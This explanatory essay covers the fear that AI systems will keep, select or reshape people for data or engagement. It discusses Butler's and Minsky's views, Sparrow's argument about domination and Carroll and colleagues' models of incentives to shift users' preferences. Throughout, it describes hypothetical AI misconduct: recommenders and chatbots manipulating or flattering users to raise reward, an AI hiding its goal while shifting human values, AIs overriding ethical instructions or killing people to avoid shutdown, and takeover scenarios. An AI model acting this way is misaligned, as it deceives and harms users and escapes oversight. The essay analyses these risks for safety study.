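# The fear that AI systems will cultivate people for data or usefulness

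## What does it mean to fear that AI would cultivate people?

The fear that AI will cultivate people is the worry that artificial intelligence, or whoever owns it, will keep, select or develop people for what they yield. The yield could be data to train on, attention, good ratings, or work that machines cannot yet do. The people may even look well cared for, but the care serves a purpose they did not choose. In most stories about dangerous AI, by contrast, the machines kill people or replace them.

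Writers have applied this worry to at least three quite different situations. Evidence for one is of little use in judging the others, so it helps to begin with an example of each.

The most far-reaching is the livestock version, in which an AI has power over human lives. *Are we the Wolves now?*, a 2025 post on the internet forum LessWrong, compares the future of humanity with the history of dogs, which earlier humans bred from wolves. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that outdoes humans at nearly everything, might similarly favour people who are docile and easy to predict. It might divide humanity into castes, some gifted at mathematics and others at getting along, and eventually replace ordinary reproduction with genetic engineering and artificial wombs. The post gives no evidence that any of this is coming and is useful only as a clear description of the fear. A milder version, from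 A. Nobody on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, is that if an AI devoted to a single task let anybody live, their only realistic role would be as its caretakers.

The feedback version of this fear doesn't require superintelligence. A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees, and its developers often train it to hold attention. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that such software could do this by steering people into a very long video series. Viewers who have already spent hours on a series tend to continue, whether or not they still enjoy it. The example is hypothetical, but it illustrates how a system could change its users because doing so helps it hold their attention.

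In the institutional version of this fear, firms and schools are what change people. In *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a public lecture at Gresham College in London, Jones (2026) points to software that analyses babies' cries, tracks employees' moods and monitors how far workers comply. Vendors present these products as support, but Jones objects that they also define what counts as normal and healthy, so that people start to adapt their habits, attention and even values to the logic of the machine. A school would be doing something similar if it taught pupils to write in whatever way an automated marker scored highest. Jones argues by analogy with pets and offers no measurements, so his examples show that the monitoring exists but not whether anyone has changed to suit it.

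### Harvesting, selecting and changing

A dairy farmer milks the herd, decides which cows to breed, and feeds the calves so they grow into better milkers. People who talk about AI "farming" humans tend not to distinguish between these acts.

Harvesting means taking what people already produce, such as posts, photographs, clicks and recorded conversations. It may be intrusive or unfair, but by itself it doesn't change the person. Selecting means choosing among people. If a company pays people to rate chatbot answers and keeps only the raters whose judgements suit it, it changes who is in the group without changing any of them. Breeding is selection over generations, and it can make a population docile without making any individual more so. Only changing people counts as shaping, which is a lasting change that a system causes in someone's values, preferences, beliefs or skills, whether or not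 anybody intended it.

Cultivation could change a person's behaviour, beliefs, values or skills. For example, a woman who uses a news app changes her behaviour if she begins to open it at breakfast as well as at night. Her beliefs change if she comes to think that crime is rising. Her values change if she comes to care more about public order than about privacy, and judges her own past votes by that standard. She loses a skill if she can no longer get through a long article.

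The app records only behaviour, so the company cannot tell from its logs whether more clicks on crime stories reflect a new belief, a new value, or a passing preference. The difficulty is also partly conceptual. Carroll and colleagues warn that nobody has a clean way to separate a person's preferences from their beliefs, which makes it hard to say what a system has changed even when it has plainly changed something. Not every change is a loss, since a reader whose beliefs change because the news app told her something true is better informed.

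### How training creates an incentive without an intention

A modern AI system is a program with an enormous number of adjustable settings, and training is the procedure that adjusts them. For a chatbot, training usually starts with imitation. The program predicts each next fragment of text in a vast quantity of human writing, and a mathematical rule adjusts the settings to bring the prediction closer to what the writer put. After enough repetitions, the program produces text much like people's. Carroll and colleagues note that language models trained on internet text also seem to pick up persuasion and manipulation.

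Next, people give feedback by rating the program's answers or picking the better of two, and developers turn those judgements into a number. A video service can skip the raters and count clicks or minutes watched. This number is the reward. In reinforcement learning, the system tries many actions, and the training rule makes the ones that brought more reward more likely. The rule uses only the reward, so it can't take into account why a person clicked or approved.

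Suppose a news app starts by choosing at random between calm and angry headlines. Readers who see angry ones for two weeks open the app more often. Each opening adds to the reward, so the app's learning rule makes angry headlines more likely. After enough rounds the app shows little else, and many of its readers are angrier than they were. Nothing in the program refers to anger, and nobody at the company decided to cause it.

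Carroll and colleagues informally define an incentive for a behaviour as existing if that behaviour increases the reward the system receives during training. In this sense there was an incentive to make readers angry, which doesn't imply that the system wanted to. They reserve "intent" for cases where the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Even then, they disclaim any theory of machine minds and insist that designers remain responsible for what they build.

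An incentive does not guarantee the behaviour. Training may stop too early, there may be too little data, or the system may settle on an adequate strategy and never find the one that earns more reward. The behaviour can also appear without an incentive, as when a chatbot copies a manipulative passage from the internet. Predicting how a system will treat its users therefore requires looking at the whole training setup, not just the reward.

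When a chatbot is trained on ratings, it can earn approval by being helpful or by getting the user to call it helpful, and the training data fit both aims equally well. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superintelligence, discusses this ambiguity. It suggests that some current systems have ended up with something like a drive to flatter, comparable to a squirrel's instinct to hoard nuts. Yudkowsky and Soares are campaigners, but the ambiguity follows from how rating works and does not depend on their larger conclusions.

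### Butler's horses and Minsky's pets

The livestock version of this fear is older than the computer. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, an Englishman who was farming sheep in the province. He applied the theory of evolution, then only a few years old, to levers, clocks and steam engines. Butler argued that machines descend from earlier machines, and that their usefulness to people does for them what natural selection does for plants and animals. Since people keep giving machines more power and more capacity to regulate themselves, he concluded, people are breeding their own successors.

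Butler wrote that man would eventually be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Man would continue to exist and even improve, and would be "probably better off" tame than wild. Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and help at the birth of new ones. People likewise depend on their animals, and it is poor policy to mistreat what one depends on. But he said this argument holds only until machines can reproduce without help, and he conceded that they might one day manage it, because human inventors would like nothing better.

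Butler's letter is partly a joke. He calls the knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe a vestigial organ, and regrets that courtship between steam engines still seems remote. But he also remarks that more men every day give their whole lives to tending machines, which is an early form of the institutional version of this fear. He ends by demanding the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, the servitude has already begun. The letter grew into part of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about an imaginary people who wrecked their machinery after a scholar convinced them that it would otherwise reduce them to domestic animals.

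The remark that modern writers quote most often is Marvin Minsky's: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was speaking of computers that had taken control, which he said people might never get back. Darrach (1970) interviewed him for *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. According to the article, governments and firms will hand more and more decisions to computers for speed and economy, until switching the machines off would do as much damage as leaving them on. A computer able to write its own programs could also write one that overrides its ethical instructions, even without malice.

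According to Darrach, Minsky also expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years. That forecast was badly wrong, which is a reason to distrust his timing. It is less of a reason to doubt the argument about dependence, which does not assume a date.

Butler's animals are kept because they are useful, while Minsky's pets are kept because somebody likes having them around, so Minsky's remark fits the word "cultivation" only loosely. Neither explains what there is to fear if the keeper is kind. Sparrow (2023) answers in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that "the pets of kind owners are still pets," drawing on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom. On this account, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at its own discretion, even if it never does, without having to answer to the other's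 interests as the other judges them.

One objection is that an AI guaranteed never to want to harm people would dominate nobody. Sparrow admits that this case is difficult for his theory. He answers that such a machine could still act against people if it wanted to, and he doubts that anyone could make it incapable of wanting to. Readers who think freedom just means that nobody is actually interfering with them will find this less convincing, and will find Butler's bargain harder to turn down. Either way, helplessness is something to fear apart from bad treatment, and good treatment doesn't remove it. Helplessness also comes in degrees. Jones contrasts the cat, which can leave by the flap in the back door, with the fish, whose whole world somebody else has engineered, and a person who can delete an app is at present much more like the cat.

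### What would have to be true

The livestock version requires the most assumptions. An AI system would need lasting control over how people live and reproduce, and a reason to keep them. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, also on If Anyone Builds It, gives two possible reasons: people stay useful to the AI, or it cares about them in particular. Some horses were kept after the motor car arrived because a few jobs still needed them, and others because their owners loved horses. Yudkowsky and Soares's site rejects usefulness as a reason, arguing that a superintelligence could put the same matter and energy to better use. For the livestock version to hold, that argument must be wrong. People must be the most efficient source of something the system requires, and must remain so as its technology improves. Breeding people would make sense only if, in addition, some kinds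 of people yield more than others and the system can either wait for generations or use engineering to avoid the wait.

Other critics question an earlier step in the argument, that AI would want to rule. An article on the website Human Progress argues that selfishness and aggression come from Darwinian evolution, not intelligence, and that it is people who are domesticating AI. This objection is weaker against the danger in the *Life* article, where a computer running an economy merely ranks efficiency above its ethical instructions. Butler had already accepted that human choice, not the struggle for life, shapes machines, and he thought this was how they would come to rule.

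The feedback version requires much less. The reward must depend on how people react, which is always the case when developers train on clicks or ratings. The system must also be able to influence people easily because, as Carroll and colleagues observe, a system with little effect on people gains little by trying to change them. They add that the optimization horizon matters, which is the number of future steps whose rewards count when training scores an action. No recommender can make someone addicted in a single step. In the news app, training that scored each headline only by its own click would mostly miss the later clicks gained by keeping a reader angry for a fortnight.

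The change also has to be real, and the system has to have caused it. A teenager's tastes will change between thirteen and sixteen whether or not she uses a video app. Comparing her with her younger self therefore can't show that the app changed her, and Carroll and colleagues favour comparing her with an estimate of how she would have developed without the recommender. Such an estimate is hard to get because outsiders can seldom study a deployed system without its owner's permission, and an owner who expects embarrassing results has little reason to give it.

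In the institutional version, who benefits matters more than the technical conditions. Somebody must gain from having people of a certain kind, an organisation must be able to reward those who fit, and the people must really change rather than pretend to while monitored. For a case to count as cultivation, the needs of the system or its owner must also set the direction of the change, whether or not the person benefits. Without that requirement, the definition would cover the typewriter, since offices wanted typists, schools taught typing, and many typists made a decent living from it. A pupil who learns to reason clearly because an automated marker rewards clear reasoning has gained a skill she can use anywhere, but if she learns only which phrases raise the mark, her skill is useful only to the marker.

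## Would a powerful AI keep people for their data, and how would it treat them?

The livestock version of this fear depends on a powerful AI having some reason to keep people. Butler thought machines would need people to maintain them, but that reason disappears once machines can build and repair each other. A need for information from people might last longer. AI developers today pay for human writing and judgement because they have no full substitute for either, and some writers think even a superintelligence would have no full substitute for them.

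Most of these writers mean to be reassuring. They argue that if people hold knowledge an AI can't get elsewhere, it has a selfish reason not to kill them, so nobody needs to work out how to make it care about them. But the fear that an AI would keep people like livestock starts from the same premise, since a farmer has a selfish reason to keep hens. It therefore matters both whether an AI that wanted information would keep people alive and how it would treat them.

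### The case that people are irreplaceable

In 2012 Kaj Sotala was collecting arguments that AI will need people, for a survey later published as Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015). He already had plenty of arguments that machines would profit from trading with people, but he also wanted reasons to think that killing people would destroy something essentially irreplaceable. So far he had two sources for that, one of them Butler.

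One answer he received was that a superintelligence spreading through space may eventually meet another civilisation, perhaps a hostile one, and would want to know in advance what such civilisations are like. It would have very few examples of how intelligent life begins, and its own origin is one of them. So it would preserve its history, study the species that built it, and run simulations of the human past. Even an AI that wanted only to make as many gold atoms as possible would have this motive, since aliens could stop it, so the argument doesn't depend on the AI being kind. The person who proposed it thought people might stay informative for billions of years, but did not claim that every superintelligence would reason this way.

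Turchin (2021) makes a similar case in *Message to Any Future AI*, an open letter that he hopes a young AI will read before it becomes too powerful to care. He suggests that the AI could use people as workers, or in simulations of its own past that might help explain why nobody has seen aliens. He estimates that the atoms in human bodies have an expected utility to an AI of less than one in ten billion, so even a slight chance that people turn out to be useful should outweigh it. He adds that an AI could reverse a decision to spare people, but not a decision to kill them.

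Tom Dekan's essay *AI Needs Us?* goes further and argues that an AI that wanted to know as much as possible would still need people, however intelligent it became. His argument starts from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given piece of data. A million zeros have very low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because there are 2ⁿ possible sequences of n tosses but fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits, so most sequences have no program much shorter than themselves. Dekan suggests that a human life, with every moment and thought counted as data, may be like the coin tosses.

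Dekan adds that human society is probably irreducible, meaning the only way to find out what it does next is to let it run. It may also be chaotic, so that tiny measurement errors grow until they ruin a prediction. He cites the physicist Michael Berry's calculation about billiard balls. By the ninth collision, a forecast must include the gravitational pull of a person standing next to the table, and by the fifty-sixth it must include every elementary particle in the universe.

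Dekan concedes that an AI could model routine behaviour well enough from averages. But rare events, such as a small invention or a shift in culture, often decide what a complex system does next, and averages miss them. An AI that wanted to learn would therefore keep humanity to check its models against.

Elon Musk based the safety plan of his company xAI on a version of this idea. In 2023 he said that the new firm would build a "maximally curious" AI, which he expected to be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not." He added that Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars. He preferred curiosity to a programmed moral code because someone would have to decide whose morality to program. Scott Alexander, who quotes these remarks in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), shares that worry about programmed morality but thinks Musk's plan would be a disaster.

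### Copies, samples and other uses for the planet

Dekan's mathematics supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. An incompressible object can't be summarised without losing something, but it can still be copied. For example, a file of a million random digits has no shorter description, but a computer can copy it in a moment and delete the original. If people are like that file, an AI trying to learn everything about them would need a great deal of storage, but it wouldn't need to keep them alive.

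Irreducibility and chaos help him more, because they concern the future. A perfect record of humanity this year doesn't contain what people will do next year, and a simulation that began from slightly wrong measurements would soon diverge from real events. This matters only if the AI cares what these particular people go on to do, rather than what people are like. Meteorologists know a great deal about rain in Paris, even though they can't say whether it will rain there on a given afternoon next spring. A simulation that diverged would still show one way human history could have gone, and might teach the AI about as much as the real history would.

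A commenter on Dekan's essay objected that, by his argument, an AI devoted to learning should turn people into computers to calculate more digits of pi. Dekan replied that a superintelligence would prefer to study more complex things, and that people are more complex than pi. He is right by Kolmogorov's measure, which is the length of the shortest program that can produce something, because a short program can print the digits of pi forever. But by the same measure, enough radio static is more complex than any person. Alexander warns that any AI whose curiosity depends on a formal definition of complexity might behave well throughout its training and later want to replace people with random noise.

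A second commenter thought an AI would need some real people, but only until it had calibrated its simulations. Dekan doubts it could ever finish. He also argues that a simulation accurate enough to be useful would contain conscious beings, so switching it off would kill them. He takes this problem from Iain M. Banks's novels. It would restrain only an AI that objected to killing, and such an AI would already have a reason to spare people.

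Even if living people remain a source of knowledge, an AI would have reason to keep them for study only if that were the best use of the land and energy they take up. Critics in the 2012 discussion doubted that it would be. If machines tend to replace the species that build them, other AIs are better evidence about aliens than people are. An AI could also create new forms of life to test particular hypotheses, whereas human history provides only one case.

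Yudkowsky and Soares's website also questions the motive. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* argues that a superintelligence could learn what it needs to without anything like curiosity, just as a chess program wins without any drive to win. If it did enjoy interesting minds, it could build more interesting ones than ours. A companion page, *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, gives a similar answer to the suggestion that AI would value diverse human viewpoints, arguing that it could design minds that were more varied than people and needed fewer resources to run. Its evidence comes from narrow tasks. In chess, a human paired with a computer plays worse than the computer alone, and doctors who use AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI by itself. These results concern people as assistants and are little guide to their value as objects of study, since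 a doctor who adds nothing to a diagnosis may still be the best evidence of how doctors think.

#### How many people would be enough?

Even a good source of knowledge yields less as the AI learns more from it, and elementary statistics gives some idea of how quickly. As an illustration, not a prediction of what an AI would measure, suppose it wants to know what share of people would behave in a certain way, and it observes n people chosen at random. If the true share is p, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). This is largest when p is one half, at about 0.98/√n.

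| People observed | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 1 |
| 1 million | about 0.1 |
| 100 million | about 0.01 |

The precision of an average grows with the square root of the number of people sampled, so making it ten times more precise takes a hundred times as many people. An AI that needed only averages could keep one city of a million people and lose almost nothing by doing without the rest of the world's 8 billion.

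Dekan's point about rare events is a good reply to this. About 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people would have a one-in-a-million trait, but a random sample of 10,000 people would have only a 1% chance of including any of them. An AI that wanted to study an extraordinary mathematician or immune system would probably not find one in a small sample.

Even so, rare traits are a reason to keep millions of people, not billions. A random sample of 3 million has a 95% chance of including at least one person with the one-in-a-million trait. An AI able to examine everybody first could instead find the 8,000 people who have the trait and keep only them. Two unrelated one-in-a-million traits occur together in one person in a trillion, so probably nobody alive has both. An AI that wanted to see the combination would have to breed or engineer it, which would be a reason to cultivate people rather than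 just preserve them.

A better argument for keeping large numbers of people is that financial panics, religions and wars arise when very many people deal with one another, and a sample of 10,000 strangers wouldn't reproduce them. An AI studying these might have to keep a whole civilisation, or several. The commenter on Dekan's essay who raised calibration also imagined thousands of planets where real people live under a sky that is fake beyond a certain distance. There would be far more people than there are now, all of them unknowingly part of an experiment.

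Turchin's argument that keeping people would take few resources also survives in part, since people who need almost nothing from the AI needn't be very useful to it. But living people need breathable air, farmland and sunlight, and providing these means leaving much of a planet as it is, which is a greater sacrifice for the AI than forgoing the atoms in their bodies. Turchin also grants that an AI might kill people to stop them from switching it off. His point about irreversibility is weaker because a sufficiently complete record of people would also keep the AI's options open, and in one heading he asks the AI to kill people "in reversible way."

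Yudkowsky and Soares think the most people could hope for is that an AI keeps a record of them. In the most plausible survival story they know of, an AI stores a description of the people it has killed and sends probes to other stars. The probes meet aliens who have their own superintelligence and buy a copy of the description. The aliens then run digital humans for their own purposes. The website calls this an alien zoo and says it is not a happy ending.

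### Fruit flies and laying hens

An AI that wanted information would therefore have a reason to keep some people, or at least a record of them, but only a weak reason to keep everyone. Wanting information wouldn't determine how it treated the people it kept. Alexander's short answer to Musk is that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, which "rarely ends well for the fruit flies."

His longer answer is that a curious AI has no particular reason to want people to do well. It might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or find both interesting and let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group. It might also keep people in tanks and poke them to see what happened. He notes that scientists have occasionally built colonies of very contented rats, but once they had learned what happened, they went back to measuring how long a rat will struggle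 before it drowns. He expects a maximally curious superintelligence to scan everybody, vaporise the originals and run simulations that need few resources, then lose interest and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

These are jokes and thought experiments, but part of the argument is hard to refute. An experimenter learns what food, freedom or friendship does for people by comparing those who have it with those who don't, and a researcher who valued only knowledge would have no reason to avoid depriving people of it. The plan to simulate history has the same problem, because most people in the past were poor and many died young, so an accurate re-enactment would have to include the famines.

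Alexander also doubts that anyone could build a maximally curious AI on purpose. Training would reward behaviour that looks curious, such as finding lost Mayan cities or sending probes to the moons of Neptune, but many different goals produce that behaviour. An AI might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and destroy the solar system first because that makes the task easiest. It might be curious about everything that exists but not about what doesn't exist yet, and forbid people to have children because they would complicate matters. He would rather have an AI that follows orders. Musk could order it to be curious, and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people.

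*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, also on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, tests the same plan by replacing "truth" and "curiosity" with symmetry, which sounds less noble. A superintelligence that loved symmetry could rearrange people's atoms into something more symmetrical, even though people are already fairly symmetrical and manufacture a lot of wheels. Even if it had an odd notion of symmetry that only humans could satisfy, the people now alive wouldn't be the best examples. It could clone the most symmetrical person, engineer improved versions, and store them using as few resources as possible.

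The website compares people kept for their data to laying hens. People still have no cheaper way to make eggs, so hens are safe as a species, but farmers who cared mainly about the number of eggs have kept them in miserable conditions. Farmers have also bred hens that lay faster than those of a thousand years ago, and meat chickens with breasts so heavy that some can't walk. Cattle farmers don't let their animals choose mates, because too much money depends on the calves. Any protection hens have comes from people who care about them, and a desire for eggs would never have produced it.

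The arrangement might not last, either. Several companies are trying to make beef without cows, and if they succeed, there will be far fewer cows. Something similar has already happened to horses. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, their number fell by more than 80 percent from its peak around 1910, even though some were still useful. An AI that kept people for their data would look for a substitute from the beginning, and each improvement in its simulations would bring it closer to one.

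Yudkowsky and Soares's book applies similar reasoning to a chatbot, in short stories about an imaginary product called Mink. Its makers train it to keep users engaged. In the first story, Mink becomes superintelligent, puts people in cages and makes them chat with it around the clock while expressing constant delight. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a toy example and say that reality would never be so simple. In the second story, Mink prefers artificial partners, so it kills everybody and builds companions that are always delighted. In later versions, Mink prefers angry partners, or strings of nonsense that set off its sense of engagement more strongly than any conversation. People survive as chat partners only in the first story, where Mink wants exactly what its makers trained it to produce.

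A goal that mentions human welfare isn't automatically safer. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a warning that a machine built to maximise the satisfaction of human preferences might alter people's brains to give them desires that are as easy as possible to satisfy.

The hen analogy has a weak point, because captivity barely changes an egg but may spoil information. A biologist who wants to know how chimpanzees live leaves them in the forest, because a caged chimpanzee mostly shows how chimpanzees behave in cages. An AI that valued knowledge of free human life would have some reason to leave people free, and this is probably the best defence of Musk's plan. But field biologists don't usually protect the animals they study from predators, and an AI that left people alone for the data might not protect them from harm either. This would fall far short of the age of plenty that Musk said he wanted,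 and people would be left alone only until the AI had a question that only an experiment could answer.

### Wolves, bees and mutual benefit

Some relations between strong and weak species are much friendlier than farming. In Ethiopia, wolves wander among gelada monkeys without attacking the infants, which would be easy prey. Zoologists' main explanation is that the monkeys make it easier for the wolves to find rodents, and the wolves protect the monkeys from other predators. The imbalance of power is greater between people and bees. People could probably wipe out bees with enough effort, but they have an interest in protecting them because bees pollinate crops.

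Optimists conclude that an AI might look after people for similar reasons, even if its goals had nothing to do with human goals. It might want human senses and hands for work in the physical world, or human teachers for its robots. It might also spare people because they could be useful later. Some optimists accept that this would be a kind of domestication but deny that domestication has to be a catastrophe. They give the example of a Bengal cat, which no longer spends its days looking for food. They add that greater intelligence makes cooperation easier, as well as conquest. Ants could be useful to people for inspecting narrow pipes, but people don't use them, largely because nobody can explain the job to an ant, whereas a superintelligence could easily explain a job to a person.

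This last point rightly corrects the assumption that a more powerful AI must be more dangerous to live alongside. But the comparisons with wolves and bees are useful only while the stronger party lacks an alternative. A wolf can't build a device for finding rodents, and farmers have no artificial pollinator as cheap as a bee. The abilities that let an AI cooperate with people would also let it replace them. If people spend their time teaching its robots, it could replace them sooner.

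The monkeys, though weaker, can also deter betrayal, because a wolf that took an infant would presumably alarm the whole herd and lose its hunting ground. People who depended on a superintelligence for everything would have no such leverage. Bees have none either, and beekeepers breed them for gentleness and honey, so even the most encouraging example of mutual benefit is also a case of keeping livestock.

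Optimists sometimes point out that extermination is rare among relations between species, but this can't settle how an AI would behave. People ignore plankton, avoid jellyfish, and have similar relations with many other species. Counting these relations gives a species that people have never noticed the same weight as one whose forest they want to clear. People have driven out rainforest animals mostly through indifference, and an AI that needed the Earth's surface for something else could be just as indifferent to people.

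### The kind keeper

Even an AI that wanted nothing from people, and was simply fond of them and treated them well, would dominate them, Sparrow argues, because it could interfere in their lives whenever it chose. He doesn't think power alone destroys freedom, since citizens of a well-run republic live under a government far stronger than they are. On Pettit's account, those citizens remain free because they can contest what the government does. It has to give them reasons they can accept, and if they remain unconvinced, they can stop it, as a last resort by overthrowing it.

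Sparrow considers whether a friendly AI could meet this standard by acting as an executive that asks people what they want and then carries it out. He grants that the idea has some merit and that AI can certainly serve as a tool. But if people couldn't overrule a superintelligence, it would consult them only for as long as it liked. Another of his objections to building an AI that is incapable of wanting to harm people is that a mistaken idea of human interests might become permanent along with its motives.

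Sparrow predicts that people would change under such a keeper. Pettit's "eyeball test" for freedom is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow argues that nobody could do this with a superintelligence, and that people would have a strong incentive to pander to it, as dogs and cats work to please whoever feeds them. They would also find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might respond. If he is right, people could make themselves tamer without any breeding programme, and without the AI wanting to change anyone.

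The best reply to Sparrow is to dispute his premise that a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to limit its power. He takes this premise from writers on superintelligence and describes it as an article of faith among them. If it is false, his conclusion doesn't follow. An army could crush any citizen, but it isn't her master if courts, voters and the soldiers' own divided loyalties would stop it. Similarly, several AI systems that restrained one another, with people holding real powers over all of them, might be much stronger than any person without dominating anybody. Sparrow could answer that AIs restraining each other on humanity's behalf would still be humanity's masters as a group, so the reply succeeds only if people keep some power that the machines can't take away. Nobody has shown how to guarantee that against a superintelligence.

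Another reply is that AI would dominate people but the benefits would be worth it. Sparrow allows that there may be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular and that people should see the prospect as a threat. Nobody is in those circumstances yet, and his more practical conclusion is that anyone who takes the risk of superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

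People who reject Sparrow's idea of freedom and would accept life as a well-kept pet should still be less willing to be kept for data. An AI that wanted to learn from people would have to interfere with their choices whenever it ran an experiment, whereas a fond owner might never interfere with a pet's.

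## Why would a system rewarded for pleasing people learn to change them?

In the feedback version of the fear, developers train a system to satisfy people, and the training leads it to change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks an AI assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewarded her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging good habits. It soothes her, and she comes to eat badly without guilt. She is sincerely satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made her original request.

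The paper credits the idea partly to a 2019 book by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who also co-wrote the paper. Russell claims that a system trained in the straightforward way to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell also co-wrote, applies this claim to recommenders. It argues that training for results over a long period gives the software a direct incentive to shift what users want.

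A system rewarded for pleasing people is like a restaurant that can raise its ratings either by cooking better food or by getting its customers used to worse food. The ratings don't show which of these happened. Most restaurants have little power over their customers' tastes, so they have to improve the food. Russell's claim matters most for a system that can change people's tastes more easily than it can improve its service.

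### Training and planning

A system could come to change people in two ways. In the first, training might reward the change without any person or machine having planned it, as with the news app's angry headlines.

A system might also change people to advance goals of its own. Suppose an AI wants the world to have more lighthouses, and is more eloquent than most people but far too weak to seize power. It could hide its goal and wait for a chance to take over, or it could write essays and make videos about lighthouses and mention them fondly to millions of users, as though everybody admired them. Human tastes in music, manners and family size have changed a great deal over the centuries, so steady persuasion might achieve a lot. An AI with only a tiny chance of taking control might reasonably prefer a good chance of shifting human values slightly.

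Such a partial takeover of human values could begin long before any AI was able to take over the world. It would also be easier to notice than a hidden plot, since the AI would have to promote lighthouses where people could see it. Whether it would be bad depends on the AI's goal. People could live happily if the goal was to have a few more lighthouses, but not if it was to make them think only about lighthouses.

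These two possibilities call for different evidence. Researchers can check whether training rewards an AI for influencing users by looking at what the reward measures and whether changing users increases it. To show that an AI is planning, they would need signs of a lasting goal, such as continuing to praise lighthouses even when this lowers its ratings. Russell's claim doesn't depend on such goals, and the mathematical work on it studies which behavior training rewards.

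### A model in which people can change

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward over its time horizon. The reward rule stays the same throughout, so if the reward stands for what a person wants, using this model means assuming that what the person wants never changes.

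Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper drops this assumption. Its Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) adds a set of cognitive states that the person can be in. A cognitive state, written θ, includes anything in the person that affects how they judge the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same action can score well in one state and badly in another. The transition rule now covers changes in the person as well as the world. For a video service, an action is the next video, θ includes the viewer's tastes, and the transition rule includes the chance that the video will change those tastes.

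People also change without a machine's influence, so the model compares each policy with one that always does nothing. A policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of how their cognitive state develops. A system has an incentive to influence the person if every policy that earns the highest expected reward does this. The definition deliberately includes side effects, so it can apply to a system that never represents the person's values. Its weak point is the do-nothing policy, because a news feed has to show something. One of the paper's examples treats ordinary news as the neutral choice, which the paper describes as somewhat arbitrary.

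If a person's preferences can change, telling a system to give them what they want is incomplete, because somebody still has to decide which preferences count. Under *real-time reward*, the person scores each step by the preferences they have at that moment. Under *final reward*, they score every step by the preferences they have at the end, including steps taken before they changed. The paper examines six other rules and finds faults in all of them, but these two are enough to show how the problem arises in common kinds of training.

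Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning loosely resemble real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's state at that moment. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings loosely resembles final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it. By then the answer may have flattered them, sounded more authoritative than it should, or left out something that would have lowered its score. Both comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions. A change of θ is also not always lasting shaping, since a rater's good mood may be gone within the hour.

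### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example is Bob, who has two possible cognitive states. In his natural state he doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and in his influenced state he is a conspiracy theorist who always wants to see them. At each step the system can push conspiracy content, which leaves Bob influenced, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob begins in his natural state, so the first push scores −100. Each later push scores +100, because the score depends on what Bob wants at the time, and by then he wants conspiracy content.

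The rewards for doing nothing appear in a twin example, which the paper describes as mathematically identical to Bob's. An AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman called Diana to exercise or leave her on the couch. Leaving her alone scores 10 when she is tired and −100 once she is energised. With these figures, the totals for Bob are:

| Number of steps | Leave Bob alone | Push every time, real-time reward | Push every time, final reward |
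|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 |

Under real-time reward, pushing Bob earns 100(H − 2) over H steps and leaving him alone earns 10H, so pushing is worse over one or two steps and better over three or more. Under final reward, pushing is better even over one step, because Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he gives the score.

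The numbers are invented, but −100 per push can still reflect a strong dislike of becoming a conspiracy theorist, because Bob's natural self would score ten pushes at −1,000. Real-time reward leaves out most of that total because it uses his natural self's score only for the first push. He could exaggerate and score the first push alone at −1,000, but Carroll and colleagues point out that his influenced self could then exaggerate too, and neither would have a reason to stop.

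Diana's case shows that the model doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Many people would be glad of a trainer that got them off the couch, even if they resented it at first, and few would want what happened to Bob, but the equations are the same for both. An incentive to influence people is therefore a reason to look closely at a system, but doesn't by itself prove that the system does harm.

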